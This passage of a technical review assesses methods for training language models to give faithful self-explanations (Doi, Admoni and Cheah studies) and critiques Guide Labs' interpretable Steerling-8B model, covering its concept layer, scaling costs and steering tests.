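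- Counterfactual replaces the word so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early".

They call these targets "pseudo-faithful" because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model behaves, and nobody can write down the true explanation beforehand. The targets also describe the model as it was before training, and training changes the model.

Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations mixed with 10,000 examples from the models' original training. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of tweets, the logical relation between two sentences and the topic of news stories. An explanation passed if making the change it described altered the model's answer. These are the pass rates for the 13B model on sentiment, in percent:

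| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Redaction | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 | 59.5 |

Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on the correct task labels produced little or no improvement in most cases, so the improvement came from the explanations themselves.

The gains also extended to other styles. On sentiment, a model trained only to name the influential word got better at blanking out words and at writing counterfactuals. The improvement on counterfactuals is notable because the model had been trained to name a word that supports its answer, not to write a new sentence that contradicts it.

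Training transferred reliably to new tasks only in the attribution style. After the 13B model was trained on sentiment, its pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. Explanations of two to five words also improved consistently only in the attribution style.

The models might have learned which kinds of words tend to pass the test, without learning anything about their own decisions. Doi and colleagues checked for fixed habits by listing the words in explanations that passed. A model trained on sentiment named words such as "hate" and "love" for tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. The model was therefore not using one fixed list of words, but a person guessing from the text alone might choose the same words it did.

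A stronger test would check whether a model explains itself better than another model can explain it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies this question for models' internal representations and mechanisms.

### Changing the explanation or the answer

Training can also improve agreement by changing the model's answers. Suppose a hint determines a model's answer, but its explanation cites the facts in the question. Training could make the explanation mention the hint or make the answer depend on the facts. The second change may produce a better model, but its explanations still don't describe how the original model decided.

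The experiments of Admoni and colleagues partly separate these cases by having the tuned model explain the original model's answers. For the 8B model with LIME, this produced most or all of the gain, so the change was mainly in the explanations. For the 3B model on ECQA, it produced only 6% of the gain with LIME and 9% with integrated gradients, so most of the improvement also required new answers. Because the model uses the same weights to answer and to explain, training it on explanations can change how it answers. Pairing the tuned model's answers with the original model's explanations would help show how much the answers contributed.

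The results of Doi and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. After training in the attribution style, the 13B model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, while its pass rate rose from 18.5% to 28.1%. The pass rate may have risen because the model's answers became less stable and now change more easily when any word is removed. Blanking out random words before and after training would show whether this happened. On sentiment, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%, so the gains in pass rate there are more convincing.

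Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use interventions instead of attributions as the training signal. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the answer changes. For example, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if they insert "secretly" before "stayed late". The explanation should mention the inserted word if the answer changes and leave it out otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its explanation follows this rule.

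They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions insertions scores 0. Training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3 with inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 with hints. These gains are much larger than those of Admoni and colleagues, although the scales are not comparable. Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other, with the highest correlation being 0.18, for Llama trained on words and tested on hints.

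This signal doesn't depend on an attribution method, but it has other weaknesses. The program that detects mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so "the word 'secretly' did not affect my choice" also counts as a mention. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled each insertion by whether it affected the model's decision, and they did not update these labels. They warn that the gains may partly come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, but they did not measure the drift. They propose recomputing the labels at every step, which would keep them up to date but would not stop the model from changing its decisions to match its explanations.

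## Steerling-8B: conditions for faithfulness built into pretraining

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) suggests designing models so that the faithfulness of their explanations is easy to measure. Andreas Madsen and co-authors did this by fine-tuning models on texts with masked words, so that masking a word to test an explanation no longer gives the model unfamiliar input. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has learned to process language without regard for explanations. Madsen then worked on Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling-8B was trained with masked words from the start and also has a layer of named concepts.

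Guide Labs argues that explanations made after training fail because nothing in the training made them valid. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text. It doesn't teach the model to respond sensibly when a word is missing, and it doesn't produce internal variables that match ideas people recognise. Methods that explain the finished model have to assume it has both. For example, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) can find information about a topic even if the model never uses that information.

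Guide Labs accepts that these methods can succeed and objects only that they aren't guaranteed to. The objection is fair, but people can check an explanation made after training, as Sundararajan and colleagues did when they inspected the architecture of their molecule network.

### The five conditions

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces five properties. These properties are always relative to a particular kind of attribution and set of interventions.

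| Condition | Requirement | Design choice | Needs labelled concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | A concept layer just before the output | No |
| Agreement | The attributions predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ | Output scores that are sums of contributions | No |
| Validity | Training included interventions of the same kind | Masked tokens in training | No |
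| Interpretation | The description of each variable is accurate | Concept labels on the training text | Yes |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a share ζ of the output, and the remainder is visible | Penalties on what the concepts leave unexplained | Only if named concepts must supply the share |

Written out, agreement requires

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat\Delta \ell| \le \xi,$$

where Δℓ is the observed change in an output score and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attributions alone imply.

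Nativeness, agreement and validity can all hold even when a variable's description is wrong. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The attribution may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand why the effect occurs.

### Masked tokens as a baseline

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces random tokens with a special mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals rather than predict the next token, as most language models do. It works in blocks of 64 tokens and can use all of the current block and every earlier one. Each block has its own masking rate, from 5% to 95%, so during training the model sees many inputs that resemble a partly masked prompt.

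Masking a word doesn't necessarily remove its information, even when the model was trained on masked text, because the model has also learned to guess missing words. In a prompt about New York City, masking "York" may change the output very little because the model can infer it from the neighbouring words. The low attribution would correctly measure the effect of masking the word, but it wouldn't show that the model ignores the city's name.

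Guide Labs defines the attribution of token i as the fall in the output score ℓ when the mask replaces that token:

$$\alpha_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Agreement is therefore automatic for single tokens, because αᵢ is the effect it is supposed to predict. The condition tests the attributions only when several tokens are removed at once.

In the film review with the interchangeable words "superb" and "delightful", masking either word alone changes nothing, so each gets an attribution of 0. If these attributions were right, masking both would also change nothing, but it lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.6. No pair of attributions is right in all three cases. The best compromise gives each word 0.2, which is off by 0.2 in each case. When features work together, as in the study-room example, attributions based on masking one feature at a time instead overstate the effect of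 removing them all.

Masked training does let us test the effect of any group of tokens directly. We can mask both words together and measure the change, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Guide Labs computes the attributions with integrated gradients, using the mask's vector as the baseline. Only the two ends of the line from the mask to the real token occurred in training, because each token was either masked or not. The points in between are blends of the two vectors, although Guide Labs describes the line as a path through states that occurred in training. These blends are a possible cause of the method's poor results on film reviews.

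Integrated gradients can also differ from the effect of removing a feature. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gives each feature ½, whereas masking either one (setting it to 0) lowers the output by 1. Moving one feature while holding the other at 1 would give 1, matching removal, but a single run with that feature masked would produce the same number with much less computation. Guide Labs does not report how closely its attributions match the effects of masking.

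### The additive concept layer

At each position in the text, the transformer produces a vector h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a vector W_y for each possible token y (a dot product) to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first divides h into parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the vector the model has learned for that concept. The second sum does the same for concepts without names, and ε is whatever is left over. There are 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, though the final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at any position. Multiplying each part by W_y splits the token's score in the same way:

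$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 5.0. The named concept "football" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "goal" is 4.0, so it contributes 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2. An unnamed concept contributes 1.1, and the remainder is 0.7. Switching off "football" and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score by exactly 3.2, to 1.8. Switching off both concepts lowers it by 4.3, to 0.7. The total contribution of a group of concepts therefore exactly equals the drop in score when the group is switched off, which isn't true for groups of tokens.

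A concept may contribute a lot to a word's score but have little effect on which word is chosen. Suppose the main alternative, "match", has a score of 4.0, of which "football" contributes 3.0. Without that concept, "goal" scores 1.8 and "match" scores 1.0. The odds of "goal" over "match" fall only from 2.7 (e¹) to 2.2 (e⁰·⁸).

The split is also exact by definition, because ε is the difference between h and the concepts. It would be exact whatever the concepts contributed. If "football" contributed −40, the remainder would be 43.9 and the total would still be 5.0. In ordinary use the parts add back up to h, so the layer doesn't alter the output. Switching off "football" changes the score only if we hold the remainder at 0.7. If we recalculate the remainder, it becomes 3.9 and the score returns to 5.0. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026), which translates the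 main components into diagrams and 33 lines of code, likewise describes Steerling-8B as a residual model.

Nativeness therefore depends on how the model learned to use the concepts, as well as on the formula. Training randomly drops part of the remainder so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily. It also starts by giving the output layer the concepts from the labels, then gradually switches to the model's own predictions. Penalties train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss and discourage overlap between the two groups.

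Guide Labs kept the remainder after testing a smaller model without it. Every score in that model came entirely from concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was about 31% instead of 36%.

Even with perfect concepts, the layer explains only the model's last step. The 32 transformer layers that gave "football" an activation of 0.8 are as opaque as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues make the same objection to earlier models with built-in explanations. Attention weights, for instance, show how much each internal vector counts, but the network has already mixed information from different words into those vectors. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and claims interpretability only for the specified attributions.

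A fixed list of concepts is also meant to reduce the problem of equally accurate models having different explanations. The list makes their explanations easier to compare, but a concept's contribution can still differ between two training runs.

### Where the concept labels come from

Guide Labs found no suitable list of concepts, so it made one. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged 44 million passages with about 14 million different tags. A clustering program grouped similar tags, Mistral Small named the groups, and Guide Labs merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

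These labels are only a partial reference explanation. They record that a passage is about football, for example, but not how much football should contribute to the score of the next word, which the model works out itself. Training also rewards the model for activating the labeled concepts whether or not they help it predict the text, so mistakes in the labels can end up in the explanations. When Mistral Small rated the smaller model's labels on new passages, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present.

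The labels apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens or more. Training therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept is active at least once among the passage's masked tokens,

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t),$$

where k_t is its activation at token t. Activations of 0.9, 0 and 0 on three tokens give 0.9, and so do activations of 0, 0 and 0.9. The label can't teach the model which word expresses the concept. Guide Labs sensibly adds up concept contributions over a passage before reporting them.

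It also tested the concept names on people. Nine participants saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, for 100 concepts in all, and tried to name each concept. They judged the list recognisable in 55% of their responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

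| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, at least for the few concepts tested. But we learn little about Steerling-8B from it, because the word lists came from the training text and not from the model's variables.

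A separate measure, which does concern the model, finds the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most. Mistral Small then rates how well they match the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Mistral Small had also written the tags and the names, so a different judge would have been more convincing. A vector can also raise the scores of the right tokens while its activation responds to something else as well. One could test whether a "sports" variable also encodes gender by changing "he" to "she" in a sports report and checking whether the activation changes, but Guide Labs reports no test of this kind.

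### The cost of the constraints

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it, both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. It says the runs cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the runs it lists for models with concepts range only from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs, and Guide Labs did not train an equally large model without concepts for comparison.

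*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the constraints impose a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. But the offset is in the exponent that relates loss to compute, so its effect on loss varies with compute. For diffusion models, ten times the compute lowered the fitted loss by 11.5% without concepts and 15.3% with them. If these fits held at larger scales, the constrained models would eventually reach a lower loss than the unconstrained ones.

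Guide Labs's explanation is more plausible: the concept layer handicaps very small models. It makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The runs are reasonable evidence that the performance penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but they don't show how large it is at 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

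Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability, and all four improved as compute increased in the small models. The table compares the predictions for Steerling-8B with its results after mid-training (a shorter second stage of training on selected data) and after instruction tuning, which taught it to answer requests.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
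|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting concept labels | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of scores due to concepts | Higher | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Match between vectors and names, out of 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

An error of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would also have an error of about 0.002.

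The overlap was 1.55, much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit that treats model size and the amount of text separately. Guide Labs presents the overlap as better than predicted, but its prediction comes from a fit that uses only total compute and explains less of the variation. The overlap then nearly doubled during instruction tuning.

The share due to concepts includes unnamed ones. In the "goal" example, it would be 4.3/5.0, or 86%, although the only named concept contributes 64%. Guide Labs does not report the named share separately, so readers cannot judge how much of an output is explained in words.

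On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% before instruction tuning. Six models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. The gap widened after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and five other models averaged 45.4% on a partly different set of benchmarks.

The concept layer may not have caused either gap. The models were trained on different texts, and Guide Labs found that it had masked too many tokens late in pretraining, which hurt Steerling-8B's general knowledge. For the same reasons, the benchmarks can't show that the concept layer did little harm to performance.

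### Changing the concepts

Steering means adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state. If the concept means what its name suggests, this should produce text about it, so steering tests the names more directly than a list of words does. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts that Guide Labs tried never became active, however strongly it added their vectors. This is a failure of validity, which Guide Labs attributed to the lack of steering during training.

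Guide Labs therefore added short phases to mid-training that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and for using words typical of it. On 72 concepts, Mistral Small's rating of how clearly the concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and its rating of the writing rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Describing the concept in the prompt instead, before mid-training, had scored 0.91 and 1.59. Compared with prompting, steering made the concept more prominent but the writing worse. Because the model had been trained to respond this way, its success shows that steering works but is weaker evidence that the concept plays the same role in ordinary text.

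Guide Labs ran all these tests on its own model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an outside test in *Interpretability without actionability*, published in March, five months before Guide Labs' report. They asked Steerling-8B to identify patients who needed urgent care. The model recognised 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed 85. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations best separated recognised dangers from missed ones, and set those activations to new values.

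Oddly, the most successful of the main settings switched the chosen concepts off. This corrected 17 of the missed cases but made the model miss 25 that it had recognised. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference between the two was not significant. If the model had relied on the chosen concepts to recognise danger, switching them off should have done more damage than switching off random ones.

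The arithmetic of the concept layer holds whatever the concepts mean, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. Some answers may have changed by chance, because Basu and colleagues sampled the model's original answers at random. They describe the concept library as medical, but only about 8% of its concepts concern medicine, so much of the relevant information may have been in the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Still, a doctor trying to correct the model through its named concepts would have done no better than by picking concepts at random.
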